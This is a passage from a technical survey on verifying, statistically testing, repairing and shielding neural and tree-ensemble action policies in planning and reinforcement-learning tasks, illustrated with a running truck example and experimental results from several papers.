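Vinzent and colleagues tested CEGAR on 27 neural policies for Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport, in which a truck must not cross a bridge while overloaded. CEGAR proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided within the limit of 12 hours per policy. The fastest proof took 9 seconds with witness splitting, and the slowest took nearly 12 hours.

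They also translated the same problems for nuXmv, a widely used model checker, and ran six of its algorithms. None proved any policy safe, although five of the six can prove safety in principle. In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, nuXmv found the failing runs of three policies roughly 10 to 20 times faster than CEGAR with witness splitting. In Transport, CEGAR was between 11 and 190 times faster than the best nuXmv algorithm. All six failures took at most four steps, so this comparison gives little evidence about failures that occur late in a run.

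Much of CEGAR's success came from heuristic search. Step 1 needs only one path to a fail state's group, so the program first explores groups that look close to failure. It measures closeness by counting the conditions on which a group differs from the fail states. In the truck example, every condition of the form "p at most …" is false in a fail state. A group with positions 8 and 9 differs on two of these conditions, so the search explores it before a group with positions 0 to 4, which differs on all four.

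CEGAR solved seven more instances with this simple estimate. For one eight-block policy, the time to find a failure fell from almost eight hours to under three minutes. Vinzent and colleagues knew of no earlier verification work that used heuristic search inside CEGAR, although heuristic search is routine in planning.

### Policies that are safe because they get stuck

The networks in these experiments could select actions whose preconditions did not hold. When that happened, the run ended, so a policy could count as safe because it got stuck before it reached a fail state. A common remedy is applicability filtering, which selects the action with the highest score among those that apply. This makes verification harder because the selected action depends on the preconditions of all the other actions.

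Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, simplified the resulting queries, which cut the time for one four-block policy from 8,550 seconds to 17. They also changed the question to match the policy's task, so that a run ends when it reaches the goal and later failures do not count. With the filter, the two 8-puzzle policies that CEGAR had proved safe were both unsafe.

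A correct proof of safety can also have little practical value, because a safe policy may never reach its goal. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), report that the 8-puzzle policies and the original Transport policies never reached the goal. Applicability filtering does not solve this, since a policy can still loop forever. The careful truck policy is also safe, but from (1, 0) it may leave the truck standing at position 5.

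### Replacing the network with decision trees

Jain and colleagues also showed that tree ensembles, a different kind of policy, can be much easier to verify. Each decision tree in the ensemble checks a series of conditions, such as whether p is below 5, and gives each action a score. The policy selects the action with the highest total. Predicate abstraction can use such a policy unchanged if a solver can answer the queries about its choices.

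One approach uses Veritas, a tool for analysing tree ensembles. Veritas searches for an input that maximises the lead of a chosen action's score over all the others. If the lead is positive, the policy can select that action. However, Veritas accepts only conditions that restrict one variable at a time, such as "p is between 0 and 4", and the queries also contain conditions that relate several variables, such as p′ = p + v′.

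Jain and colleagues turn these conditions into additional trees. Suppose the total scores range from −5 to 12. For each combination of values that violates an action's condition, they add a tree that subtracts 17 points from that action's score. The action then scores at most −5, so it cannot beat any other action. The number of such trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but most conditions in these tasks involve only a few. Real-valued variables have infinitely many combinations, so for them the method uses the ranges between the trees' thresholds.

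The policies were tree ensembles trained to imitate neural networks. The ensembles nearly always selected the same action as their neural teachers and reached the goal about as often, except in some tasks based on an Airbus logistics problem. They were also faster to verify in all but one comparison, often by orders of magnitude. For several ensembles, the program completed a safety proof, sometimes within seconds, while the analysis of the neural teacher ran out of time after 12 hours.

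Predicate abstraction's advantage over nuXmv was less clear than for neural networks. It did better in Blocksworld and, in most cases, in Transport. In the other tasks with whole-number variables, the two were roughly equal without applicability filtering, and some nuXmv algorithms were faster when filtering was used.

A proof about the trees does not apply to the network they imitate. In a robot navigation task studied by Jain and colleagues, one neural policy could drive the robot into a wall, but the trees trained on it were safe. In the last step before the wall, the trees turned the robot instead of moving it forward. Nothing in the training encouraged this difference, so it was a coincidence. The guarantee holds only if the deployed system runs the trees instead of the network.

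### Networks made of logical formulas

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tries a representation closer to a neural network. A formula neural network first converts the state into true-or-false values. Each hidden neuron combines some of these values with either "and" or "or", and a final layer scores each action by a weighted sum of the results. The careful truck policy needs only one hidden neuron, "p is below 5 and v is below 2". If a true result adds 2 points to "faster", while "slower" always gets 1 point and "hold" gets 0, the network selects exactly the actions described above.

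Training adjusts which answers each neuron uses. The logical operations have no useful gradients, so training replaces them with smooth approximations when calculating weight updates. Putrich and colleagues trained these networks to imitate neural teachers, either by classification, where the network learns to select the teacher's action, or by regression, where it learns to reproduce the teacher's scores for all the actions.

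Putrich and colleagues then tried to verify policies for 26 tasks, with a limit of 24 hours for each. The table shows the results for the neural teachers and for formula networks whose yes-or-no questions came from the task model. When there were several trained versions, they chose the one with the best verification result.

| Policy | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No verdict | Average share of runs reaching the goal |
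|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% |
| Formula network, classification | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% |
| Formula network, regression | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% |

The formula networks led to many more verdicts than the neural teachers did, but the additional verdicts were all "unsafe". Sampling can often show much sooner that a policy is unsafe. Of the 21 neural teachers without a verdict, 18 failed in ordinary simulated runs.

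Speed is a stronger argument for formula networks. In two tasks, proving safety took 1,523 and 22,528 seconds for the neural teacher, but 35 and 43 seconds for the regression-trained network. The choice of yes-or-no questions also mattered. When the questions covered every possible value of every variable, the network's formulas contained an average of 47 to 65 conditions, depending on the training method. Taking the questions from the action preconditions, the goal and the failure condition reduced the average to between 6 and 8, and many more analyses finished in time.

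Regression was better at producing provably safe policies but often worse at reaching the goal. Putrich and colleagues suggest choosing the training method for each task, which they consider practical because an operator would use the same policy for a long time. In Transport, regression could be a good choice because the network it trained was provably safe, although its teacher was not, and reached the goal only slightly less often.

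### Searching forward with whole sets of states

Predicate abstraction saves work by ignoring some differences between states. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), Schubert and Höller keep all the differences and save work by storing sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). The backward search described in the previous section also used BDDs and ran out of memory.

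A BDD represents a state as a string of bits. If the truck's positions range from 0 to 15 and its speeds from 0 to 7, four bits encode the position and three the speed. There are 40 fail states, but the condition "p is at least 11" depends only on the four position bits, so a diagram with four decision nodes represents all 40.

The search begins with the set of start states. At each step, it checks whether the current set contains a fail state and removes any goal states, since runs end there. It then groups the remaining states by the action the policy selects, applies each action to its group and combines all the possible results into the next set. The table shows this search from (1, 0) for the truck's original policy, which goes faster whenever p is below 5.

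| Step | States the truck can be in |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 1), (3, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 2), (5, 3), (6, 3), (7, 4) |
| 3 | (7, 2), (7, 3), (8, 2), (8, 4), (10, 3) |
| 4 | (8, 1), (9, 1), (9, 2), (11, 3), (12, 2) |

At step 2, for example, the policy goes faster from (4, 2) and brakes from the other three states. The fourth step produces two fail states, (11, 3) and (12, 2), so the policy is unsafe. The search can recover a failing run by tracing either fail state back through the earlier sets.

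With the careful policy, the same search reaches 18 states in six steps. The seventh step adds no new state, which proves the policy safe when it starts from (1, 0). Schubert and Höller's published pseudocode stops only when two consecutive sets are equal. If a policy alternated between two states, the search would never stop, so it should record every state it has reached.

The difficult part is grouping states by the action the policy chooses without calling the policy on each one. Schubert and Höller tried two methods for tree ensembles. One follows all the trees together and splits the state space into regions where the policy chooses the same action. It can stop splitting early if, for example, the leading action is 13 points ahead and the remaining trees can reduce its lead by at most 12. The other converts each tree into a decision diagram with scores at its ends, adds the diagrams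 together and replaces each total with the highest-scoring action.

Doing this for the entire state space usually took far longer than the search itself. The most successful version therefore adds up the diagrams afresh at every step, but only for the states in the current set. It solved 27 of 30 benchmark instances, while predicate abstraction with Veritas solved 26. The main difference was in speed on the harder instances:

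| Instance | Incremental BDD search | Predicate abstraction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six blocks, 20 boosted trees | 138 s | 3,153 s | safe |
| Eight blocks, 30 boosted trees | 1,459 s | 12,140 s | safe |
| Transport, 10 boosted trees | 2 s | 1,075 s | unsafe |

In Transport, the search finds a failure quickly because the policy fails after a single step. The two Blocksworld results are proofs that cover runs of any length, and each took about 80 search steps.

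Forward search probably works better than the backward search because it starts from the permitted start states and follows a single policy, so it never has to represent the many dangerous states that this policy does not reach. However, its result applies only to that policy and those start states. It also uses tree structure, so it does not transfer directly to neural networks. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend predicate abstraction to outcomes with known probabilities.

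Neither the incremental search nor predicate abstraction finished on two instances with large ensembles of deep trees, one in Blocksworld and one in Transport. Schubert and Höller's region-splitting method proved both policies safe, with best times of 4,339 and 3,472 seconds. No method proved the policy in the remaining instance, which has eight blocks and 20 boosted trees, safe or unsafe. The incremental search showed only that this policy cannot fail within its first 28 steps.

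## What can be shown when outcomes are random?

If the truck's brakes can fail at every attempt, a worst-case analysis classifies every state in which the truck is moving as unsafe, however unlikely a crash is. Suppose the brakes fail 1% of the time, leaving the speed unchanged. From (5, 1), the original policy passes position 10 only if the brakes fail six times in a row, which has a probability of one in a trillion. The analysis classifies this state as unsafe, the same as (10, 5), from which a crash is certain.

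Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* with networks that generate climb and descend instructions for pilots. Earlier analyses checked whether a collision was possible when both aircraft could accelerate within a given range. If the range is wide enough to be realistic, some combination of accelerations probably leads to a collision, so the network fails the check even if that combination almost never occurs.

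If the model includes probabilities, we can ask whether the probability of ever reaching a fail state is at most b from every start state. With b = 0, this is the same as the earlier question. If the model gives probabilities for only some outcomes, the bound has to hold for the worst choice of the others.

### Why one failing run may not be enough

Suppose the brakes always work and the truck surges 10% of the time when it goes faster. The original policy has five possible runs from (1, 0):

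| When the truck surges | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | stops at position 10 |
| Third step only | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | fails |
| Second step | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | stops at position 8 |
| First step only | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | stops at position 9 |
| First and second steps | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | fails |

The policy therefore fails with probability 0.081 + 0.010 = 0.091. The run with probability 0.081 is enough to refute the claim that the policy fails at most 5% of the time. We need both failing runs to refute a bound of 8.5%. A bound of 10% is correct, so no set of runs can refute it.

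A counterexample to a bound on the probability of failure is a set of failing runs whose probabilities add up to more than the bound. The set can be very large if a policy has many unlikely ways to fail.

### Searching for the highest probability of failure

Planners have long dealt with a similar problem, called MaxProb, which is to find the highest probability with which any policy can reach a target. The target is usually the goal, but it can also be the set of fail states. The highest probability V satisfies

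V(s) = 1, if s is a target state;

V(s) = 0, if the run has ended elsewhere;

V(s) = max over choices c of [ sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, c) × V(s′) ], otherwise.

Once the policy is fixed, the only choices left are among outcomes for which the model gives no probabilities. An abstraction adds more choices because it groups many states together, and the analysis has to allow for the worst state in each group.

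Value iteration can solve these equations but has to list every reachable state. A heuristic search avoids this by giving each new state an estimated value that is never too low, such as 1, and following only the choices that currently look best. If one choice has a value of 0.6 and the estimate for another has fallen to 0.4, the search doesn't need to explore the second any further.

LRTDP works this way, but loops can leave it with a wrong estimate. As in the worst-case version, the equation for a truck standing at (10, 0) has more than one solution. If the search starts from 1, the estimate stays at 1, although the truck will never fail. Starting from 0 would again give the correct solution, but the search cannot safely ignore a choice based on an estimate that may be too low.

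Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, solved this problem with a method called FRET (find, revise, eliminate traps). For MaxProb, it works as follows:

1. Run a heuristic search such as LRTDP until the estimates settle.
2. Look for traps, which are groups of states that contain no target and that the best-looking choices never leave.
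3. If no choice at all leads out of a trap, set the value of its states to 0. Otherwise, give them the value of the best way out and treat them as a single state from then on.
4. Repeat until there are no traps.

On 15 tasks about stacking blocks that can explode, FRET with LRTDP solved six before it ran out of memory, and value iteration solved four. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, pointed out that only FRET had used a method for recognising hopeless states, so the search may not have caused the improvement. Their own tests on 1,089 tasks give clearer evidence that the search helps, because it increased the number of tasks solved by 9% even with a starting estimate of 1 for every state.

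They also improved FRET. At first, almost every state has the estimate 1, so almost all choices tie for best, and the original version looks for traps in nearly the whole state space. Their version considers only one best choice per state, and it solved 32% more of the tasks with loops. Checking a fixed bound can take even less work, because the search keeps both a lower and an upper estimate and stops when the lower one exceeds the bound or the upper one falls below it.

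### Adding probabilities to predicate abstraction

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues used FRET and LRTDP to extend predicate abstraction to random outcomes. A connection now leads from one group of states to several, for example to one group with probability 0.9 and to another, reached in a surge, with probability 0.1. The solver has to consider all outcomes of an action in one query, but this slowed construction of the abstraction only slightly.

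States in the same group can behave differently, so a group may have several connections of this kind. The search picks the worst, which means that the abstract probability of failure is never lower than the real one. If it is within the bound, the policy is safe in this sense. If it is above the bound, the program collects abstract failing paths, most likely first, until their total exceeds the bound. It then has to check whether the counterexample is real. There are four ways in which it can be false:

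| | The environment rules it out | The policy rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| **A single path** | No real run follows the path | Real runs could follow it, but the policy selects a different action |
| **A set of paths** | No single start state allows enough of the paths | One start state would allow enough of them, but the policy follows them only from different start states |

The top row is familiar from the version without probabilities. The bottom row is a problem because every run has only one start state. Suppose the truck may start at (1, 0) or (4, 2), and the current conditions do not distinguish these states. From (4, 2), the path that fails after a surge at the first step has probability 0.1. From (1, 0), the path that fails after a surge at the third step has probability 0.081. If the program adds these probabilities, it gets 0.181, which seems to refute a bound of 15%. But the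 truck fails with probability 0.1 from (4, 2) and 0.091 from (1, 0), so the bound holds.

To remove this false alarm, the program adds conditions that separate the start states, here "p is at most 1" and "v is at most 0". It checks the environment first because this does not involve the network. For the environment, a solver can find the start state that allows the most probable set of real paths. Solvers that can do the same for a neural network are still limited, so the program only checks whether the policy follows all the paths in that set from one start state. This check can miss a different set that would refute the bound, in which case the program refines the abstraction and tries again. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the program always finishes and that its results are correct.

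The program can also estimate the probability of failure by repeating the procedure with different bounds. Each real counterexample gives a lower bound on this probability, and each abstraction gives an upper bound. In the experiments, the program started with a bound of 0, changed it in steps of 0.05, kept the conditions it had already found, and stopped when the upper and lower bounds were at most 0.05 apart. For the truck starting at (1, 0), the more likely of the two failing runs gives a lower bound of 0.081. Once the abstraction is fine enough to give an upper bound of 0.12, the program can stop without finding the other failing run.

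### How well this worked for 32 policies

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 neural policies on versions of Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport in which random events can cause failures. In Transport, for example, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. They allowed 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per policy.

| Result | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Finished: failure probability at least 0.95 | 10 |
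| Finished: failure probability between 0.17 and 0.41 | 6 |
| Not finished, but the bounds were less than 0.3 apart | 5 |
| Not finished, with an upper bound still at 1 and a lower bound of 0.19 or less | 11 |

The analyses that finished took between 18 seconds and almost 11 hours. None of the four Transport analyses finished. The lowest upper bound for any policy was 0.19, so the experiments don't show whether the method can certify a policy that rarely fails. The bounds also describe the worst start state, so a policy with a value near 1 may do much better from others.

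The size of the counterexamples was one difficulty. For eight policies, the program collected more than 10,000 paths, and six of these analyses did not finish. Policies with applicability filtering were again especially hard to analyze, and nine of those 13 analyses did not finish.

The program sometimes needed to reuse conditions across different bounds. For one four-block policy, it could not verify a bound of 0.5 within the limits when it tried that bound directly, but it verified it after 2,056 seconds when it worked through the bounds in steps.

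Five established probabilistic model checkers did far worse than the new method. Storm solved one instance in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 seconds for the new method, and every other attempt with these tools ran out of time or memory. But the tools do not accept neural networks as input, so Vinzent and colleagues had to translate each network into a component of the model. The comparison shows that this translation works badly, but it does not show that model checkers are unsuitable for learned policies.

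### Building only the part that the policy can reach

A model checker can analyze a policy without access to the network's internals if another program calls the policy and records its decisions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes a method that begins at the start state, queries the policy, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of failure. The table of the truck's five runs is a small calculation of this kind.

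The method also works for policies that choose their actions at random. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy selects action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s′ | s) = sum over a of π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

For example, suppose a truck policy at (4, 2) goes faster with probability 0.8, and going faster leads to the unsafe state (8, 4) with probability 0.1. The policy then reaches (8, 4) with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

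An earlier tool simplified randomized policies by always taking the most likely action. Gross and Spieker show that this can be misleading. In an abstract version of the game Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and has to avoid falling objects, the probability of a collision was 0 under the simplified policy but 1 under the real one. The real policy occasionally made less likely moves, and the game continued until one of them led to a collision.

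The number of reachable states, rather than the size of the network, limits this method. The chain for Crazy Climber had 40,960 states and took 1,313 seconds to build and check. The entire game without the policy had the same number of states, and Storm needed 0.4 seconds for it, so nearly all of the 1,313 seconds went into calling the network and building the chain step by step.

### Continuous states and intervals of probabilities

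If positions and speeds are real numbers, a program cannot list the states one by one. Katz and colleagues divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find every action the policy might select in each cell. They then compute the probability of a near mid-air collision, assuming the worst action and the worst next cell each time. For each cell, this gives an upper bound on the collision probability from any state in it.

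The usefulness of the bound depends largely on the size of the cells. In a simplified version of the problem, the first division into cells gave an upper bound of 1, which provides no information. After the program split the cells whose possible successors had very different collision probabilities, the bound fell to 0.0305. For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 for all encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. The model is deliberately harsh, since pilots told to climb or descend accelerate the wrong way 20% of the time.

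*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles continuous states and random policies together. Within a region of states, a policy might choose "faster" with a probability of 0.6 in some states and 0.9 in others. The abstraction stores the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 and uses the worst value in it. If the interval is too wide, the method splits the region.

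The resulting upper bounds apply only to short runs, of 6 to 20 steps in the experiments. For a car that must not hit the car in front, the best bound was 0.031 over seven steps, and computing it took 152 minutes. A high upper bound may reflect a coarse abstraction instead of a dangerous policy. In a task where the agent has to keep a ball bouncing, one analysis with rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 0.63, but a similar analysis with octagonal regions proved that the same policy could not fail within 20 steps.

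### Estimating the probability from sampled runs

Instead of doing these calculations, one can simulate the policy many times and count the failures. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) uses an MDP to generate the outcomes and calls the network for each decision. As *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* notes, the network can remain a black box, but the method still needs a formal model that a program can execute.

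Gros and colleagues applied this method to the Racetrack benchmark. They estimated the probability of crashing or reaching the goal from every position on the map, with an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. The confidence level applies to each estimate separately, so on a map with 1,000 positions, one could expect up to 50 estimates to be off by more than 0.01.

These maps showed problems that were not visible in the average reward during training. One policy earned slightly more reward after 90,000 training runs than after 70,000, but the extra training had made it much worse in an area near the start, where its chance of reaching the goal fell below 25%. When Gros and colleagues made the road more slippery, they also calculated the best achievable probability of reaching the goal, to distinguish the policy's weaknesses from unavoidable failures.

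The number of runs needed barely increased with the size of the map, even when the model had almost 150 million states. It depended more on the policy. Policies that nearly always crashed or nearly always succeeded needed far fewer runs than those with mixed results. Larger maps did make each run longer, so the time per position increased roughly in proportion to the map size.

The methods therefore differ in what they guarantee as well as in speed:

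| Method | Result | Start states covered | Length of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate abstraction (Vinzent and colleagues) | Lower and upper bounds | All | Unlimited |
| Cells (Katz and colleagues) | Upper bound | All | 40-second encounters |
| Intervals (Bacci and Parker) | Upper bound | All | 6 to 20 steps |
| Policy's Markov chain (Gross and Spieker) | Exact probability | One | Unlimited |
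| Sampling (Gros and colleagues) | Estimate with a confidence level | One at a time | Up to 10,000 steps |

### What it takes to bound a one-in-a-million risk

An error of 0.01 is far too large if the acceptable failure rate is one in a million. About 3 million runs without a failure support a bound of one in a million with 95% confidence, just as 3,000 support a bound of one in 1,000. If each run has 20 decisions and each call to the network takes 1 to 4 milliseconds, as in the Racetrack experiments, the calls alone take 17 to 67 hours on one processor. Many processors can share this work.

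The policy also has to be considerably better than the bound to be likely to pass such a test. A policy that fails once in 2 million runs meets the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without failing. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim.

Estimating the rate can take many more runs than bounding it. The Okamoto bound, one of the statistical methods available in the tool that Gros and colleagues used, gives the number of runs needed for an error of at most ε at 95% confidence:

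n = ln(40) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01, this is about 18,400 runs, and for ε = 0.000001, about 1.8 trillion. The formula requires so many runs because it has to hold for any failure rate, including 50%. If the true rate is about one in a million, roughly 4 million runs are enough for the same absolute error, but that error could be almost as large as the rate itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes about 400 million runs.

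Adaptive stress testing can find a likely failure with far fewer simulations, and the probability of that run is a lower bound on the failure rate. Like any guided search, it provides no upper bound. An abstraction could in principle prove an upper bound of one in a million without sampling. But the smallest upper bound in the experiments with abstractions described here was 0.006, which is 6,000 times higher than one in a million, except in cases where the abstraction ruled out failure completely.

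## Can the results be used to repair or guard the policy?

The methods described so far find and explain failures but do not change the policy. Engineers can use the results to repair the policy before deployment, or to build a shield, a component that checks the policy's actions at run time.

### Changing the faulty decisions

Cascioli and colleagues built a repair loop for tree ensembles. Each round works as follows:

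1. Guided fuzzing looks for failing runs.
2. Fault analysis finds the faults in these runs.
3. The repair step changes the policy so that it picks a different action in every state where the loop has found a fault, including faults from earlier rounds.
4. If fuzzing and fault analysis find nothing new, a verifier tries to prove the policy safe. If it finds a failing run instead, that run goes to the fault analysis.

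For any given state, each tree ends in one leaf, which contains the scores that the tree gives to the actions. The repair step changes the scores in these leaves as little as possible. It minimises the sum of all the changes, subject to the following condition for every fault, where a is the faulty action in state s:

new total score of a in s < highest new total score of any other applicable action in s.

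This is a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem with fast solvers. The whole-number variables specify which of the other actions should rank above the faulty one.

Two small trees can represent the truck's original policy:

| Question | Scores if yes | Scores if no |
|---|---|---|
| Is p below 5? | faster 2, slower 0 | faster 0, slower 2 |
| Is v below 2? | faster 1, slower 0 | faster 0, slower 1 |

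"Hold" always scores 0. At (4, 2), "faster" gets 2 points and "slower" gets 1, so the policy chooses "faster", which is the fault. The smallest repair shifts slightly more than one point, for example by raising "slower" from 1 to 2.1 in the last leaf of the second tree. The truck now brakes at (4, 2) and also at (3, 2), the other fault, because both states end in the same leaves. At speeds 0 and 1 it still accelerates. The repaired policy is the careful policy from the earlier safety proof, so repairing one fault has made the truck safe. However, the truck may now stop at position 5.

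Changing the scores is sometimes not enough to repair the policy. If two states share all their leaves, the trees give both the same scores, so no change of scores can help when the faults in the two states together rule out every action. The program then adds a tree that separates the states. Neural networks are harder to repair this way because any weight may influence the decision in any state.

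### How much safer the repaired policies were

Cascioli and colleagues report results for 21 policies. They proved six safe after repair and made another 12 safer but did not prove them safe. The loop ran out of time or memory before it produced a repaired version of two policies, and no safe policy exists for the last one. The table shows some of the results. A start state counts as unsafe if the policy can fail from it.

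| Task | Unsafe start states | Runs reaching the goal | Faults found | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, version 1 | 1.1% → 0% | 92% → 78% | 1 | yes |
| Blocksworld, version 2 | 1.3% → 0% | 92% → 37% | 15 | no |
| Airbus logistics, medium size | 100% → 0% | 69% → 100% | 2,574 | yes |
| One-way line, large | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 99% | 11,349 | no |
| Two-way line, large | 81% → 0.3% | 0% → 0% | 14,185 | no |
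| Two-way line, small and icy | 100% → 0% | 17% → 14% | 989 | yes |

In most tasks, the repaired policy reached the goal at least as often as before, partly because a run that ends in failure cannot reach the goal. Cascioli and colleagues name Blocksworld as the only exception, where the repairs made the policy loop, but their figures also show a slight drop on the small icy two-way line. Some policies became safer but never reached the goal, either before or after the repair.

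Changing shared leaves did much more than correct individual decisions. A comparison repair gave each of the same faults its own extra tree, which penalised the faulty action only in the state where the fault occurred. On the large one-way line, this left 95% of the start states unsafe, compared with 1.2% when the shared leaves were changed.

Solving the optimisation problem usually took seconds, but it took 45 hours in the medium-sized Airbus task, where the loop needed 22 rounds and nearly doubled the number of trees. Verification often ran out of time or memory. Leaving it out of the loop changed the share of unsafe start states in only one task, the small icy two-way line. There, fuzzing alone left 29% of the start states unsafe, and the verifier then found failing runs that led to further repairs.

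### Can a repair create new faults?

The repair step only forbids the faulty action, and the replacement may be no better. At (4, 4), for example, going faster is a fault, but so is holding the speed, because it takes the truck to (8, 4). If the repair replaces "faster" with "hold", the loop has to find a second fault in the same state. A repair can also change correct decisions, because other states use the same leaves.

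The loop still makes progress because it never lifts a ban. A safe state always has at least one action that is not a fault, so the bans cannot exclude every action there. Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a safe policy if the number of states is finite, every start state is safe, and time and memory are unlimited. In practice it can take many rounds. In Transport, it needed 16 to deal with 26 faults. The published counts do not separate faults that a repair created from faults that earlier rounds had missed.

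### Training on the bugs that testing finds

Reinforcement learning can repair a policy less directly, by training the agent in the states where it does badly. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, tried this on the spacecraft landing task. They paused training at regular intervals to test the policy, then started some training runs from the bugs they found. They increased the share of these runs as training progressed, and kept older bugs so that the policy would not lose the ability to handle them.

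They trained ten policies this way and ten in the normal way, and recorded the version with the fewest bugs from each training run. The guided policy had fewer bugs in eight of the ten comparisons and the same number in the other two. The guided policies averaged 10.9 bugs, compared with 16.7 for the normally trained ones. Guided training also reached a higher peak reward in nine of the ten comparisons.

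Eniser, Lin and colleagues extended the experiment to six environments in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025). Before training, they generated 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with an easier and a harder version of the same situation. They tested the policy on every pair about 50 times during training. If the policy repeatedly earned less reward from the easier state than from the harder one, they added the easier state to the collection of bugs. A state could be added several times, which made it more likely to be used as a start state.

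The probability of starting a training run from a bug was

α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one recent run to the next, as a fraction of the highest recent reward. When the rewards fluctuate, the agent therefore returns to ordinary start states. The constant α was 0.5 in five environments and 0.35 in the sixth, where a higher value could hurt performance from ordinary start states.

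The researchers then compared policies with similar rewards. Guided training led to clearly fewer bugs in the spacecraft and highway tasks, and slightly fewer in two grid tasks. The results were mixed for a walking robot and a road intersection, where guided training led to more bugs in one range of rewards. It also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often. Eniser and colleagues suspect that in hard tasks the policy forgets how to handle ordinary start states while it trains on bugs, and then has to relearn this. If there are few bugs to train on, the policy may adapt only to those.

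### Can retraining hide the remaining bugs?

A policy trained on a set of test states will probably do better on them than on other states. Eniser and colleagues took both the bugs for training and the final bug counts from the same fixed pool of state pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to that pool, and testing on a fresh set of pairs would show how much.

The test oracle is also a problem because it compares the policy only with itself. If retraining makes the policy fail in both the easier and the harder situation, the oracle stops reporting the bug even though the bug remains. Comparing policies with similar rewards makes this explanation of the results less likely but does not rule it out.

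Cascioli and colleagues tested their repairs more strictly. They ran the loop on up to 10,000 start states and then measured safety on 10,000 different ones, except in five tasks that had too few start states for two separate groups. If a policy is safe from all 10,000 new states, we can be 95% confident that it is unsafe from fewer than about 0.03% of all start states. This bound assumes that each state is checked exhaustively. Where that took too much computation, they sampled 100 runs per state instead.

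### A shield for the truck

A shield does not change the policy. It needs a set of safe states and a rule that permits an action only if every outcome stays inside this set. For the truck, the safe states are those where D = p + v(v−1)/2 is at most 10. At (4, 2), the shield makes the following decisions:

| Action | Possible outcomes | D afterwards | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | (7, 3) or (8, 4) | 10 or 14 | blocks |
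| Hold | (6, 2) | 7 | permits |
| Slower | (5, 1) | 5 | permits |

The shield also blocks "faster" at (3, 2) but permits it at (1, 0) and (2, 1). With the shield, the original policy cannot fail from (1, 0).

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to reinforcement learning. The method uses a simplified model of the environment and computes the shield in advance by solving the two-player safety game described in the first section. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it decides or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It also works during training, when the agent still tries actions at random. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, and the amount of computation needed to build the shield does not depend on the size of the policy's network.

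If no risk is acceptable, this rule cannot be improved. It prevents every failure and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. But it can block far too much because it ignores how likely an outcome is. If every attempt to brake the truck had some chance of failing, however small, the shield would never let a stationary truck move.

### Allowing a limited amount of risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compared each action with the safest one available. Let risk(a) be the lowest possible probability of eventually failing after action a. Their shield permits a if

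δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action.

With δ = 0.5, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits all actions. In the game PAC-MAN and a simulation of warehouse robots, agents trained with this shield violated the safety rules less often than unshielded agents, performed better, and needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes.

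However, the rule does not limit the total risk. Suppose a similar shield allows decisions that each add a 1% chance of failure. After 100 such decisions, the probability that the agent has failed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The original rule can also be too strict. If some action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, for any positive δ.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that this difficulty is fundamental. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent to room A or room B. In each room it can choose a harmless action or one that certainly leads to failure, and the overall probability of failure may be at most 50%. A policy that chooses the harmful action in only one room is acceptable, but one that chooses it in both always fails. When the agent proposes the harmful action in room A, the shield cannot determine what the agent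 would have done in room B. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, but permitting it in both rooms is unsafe.

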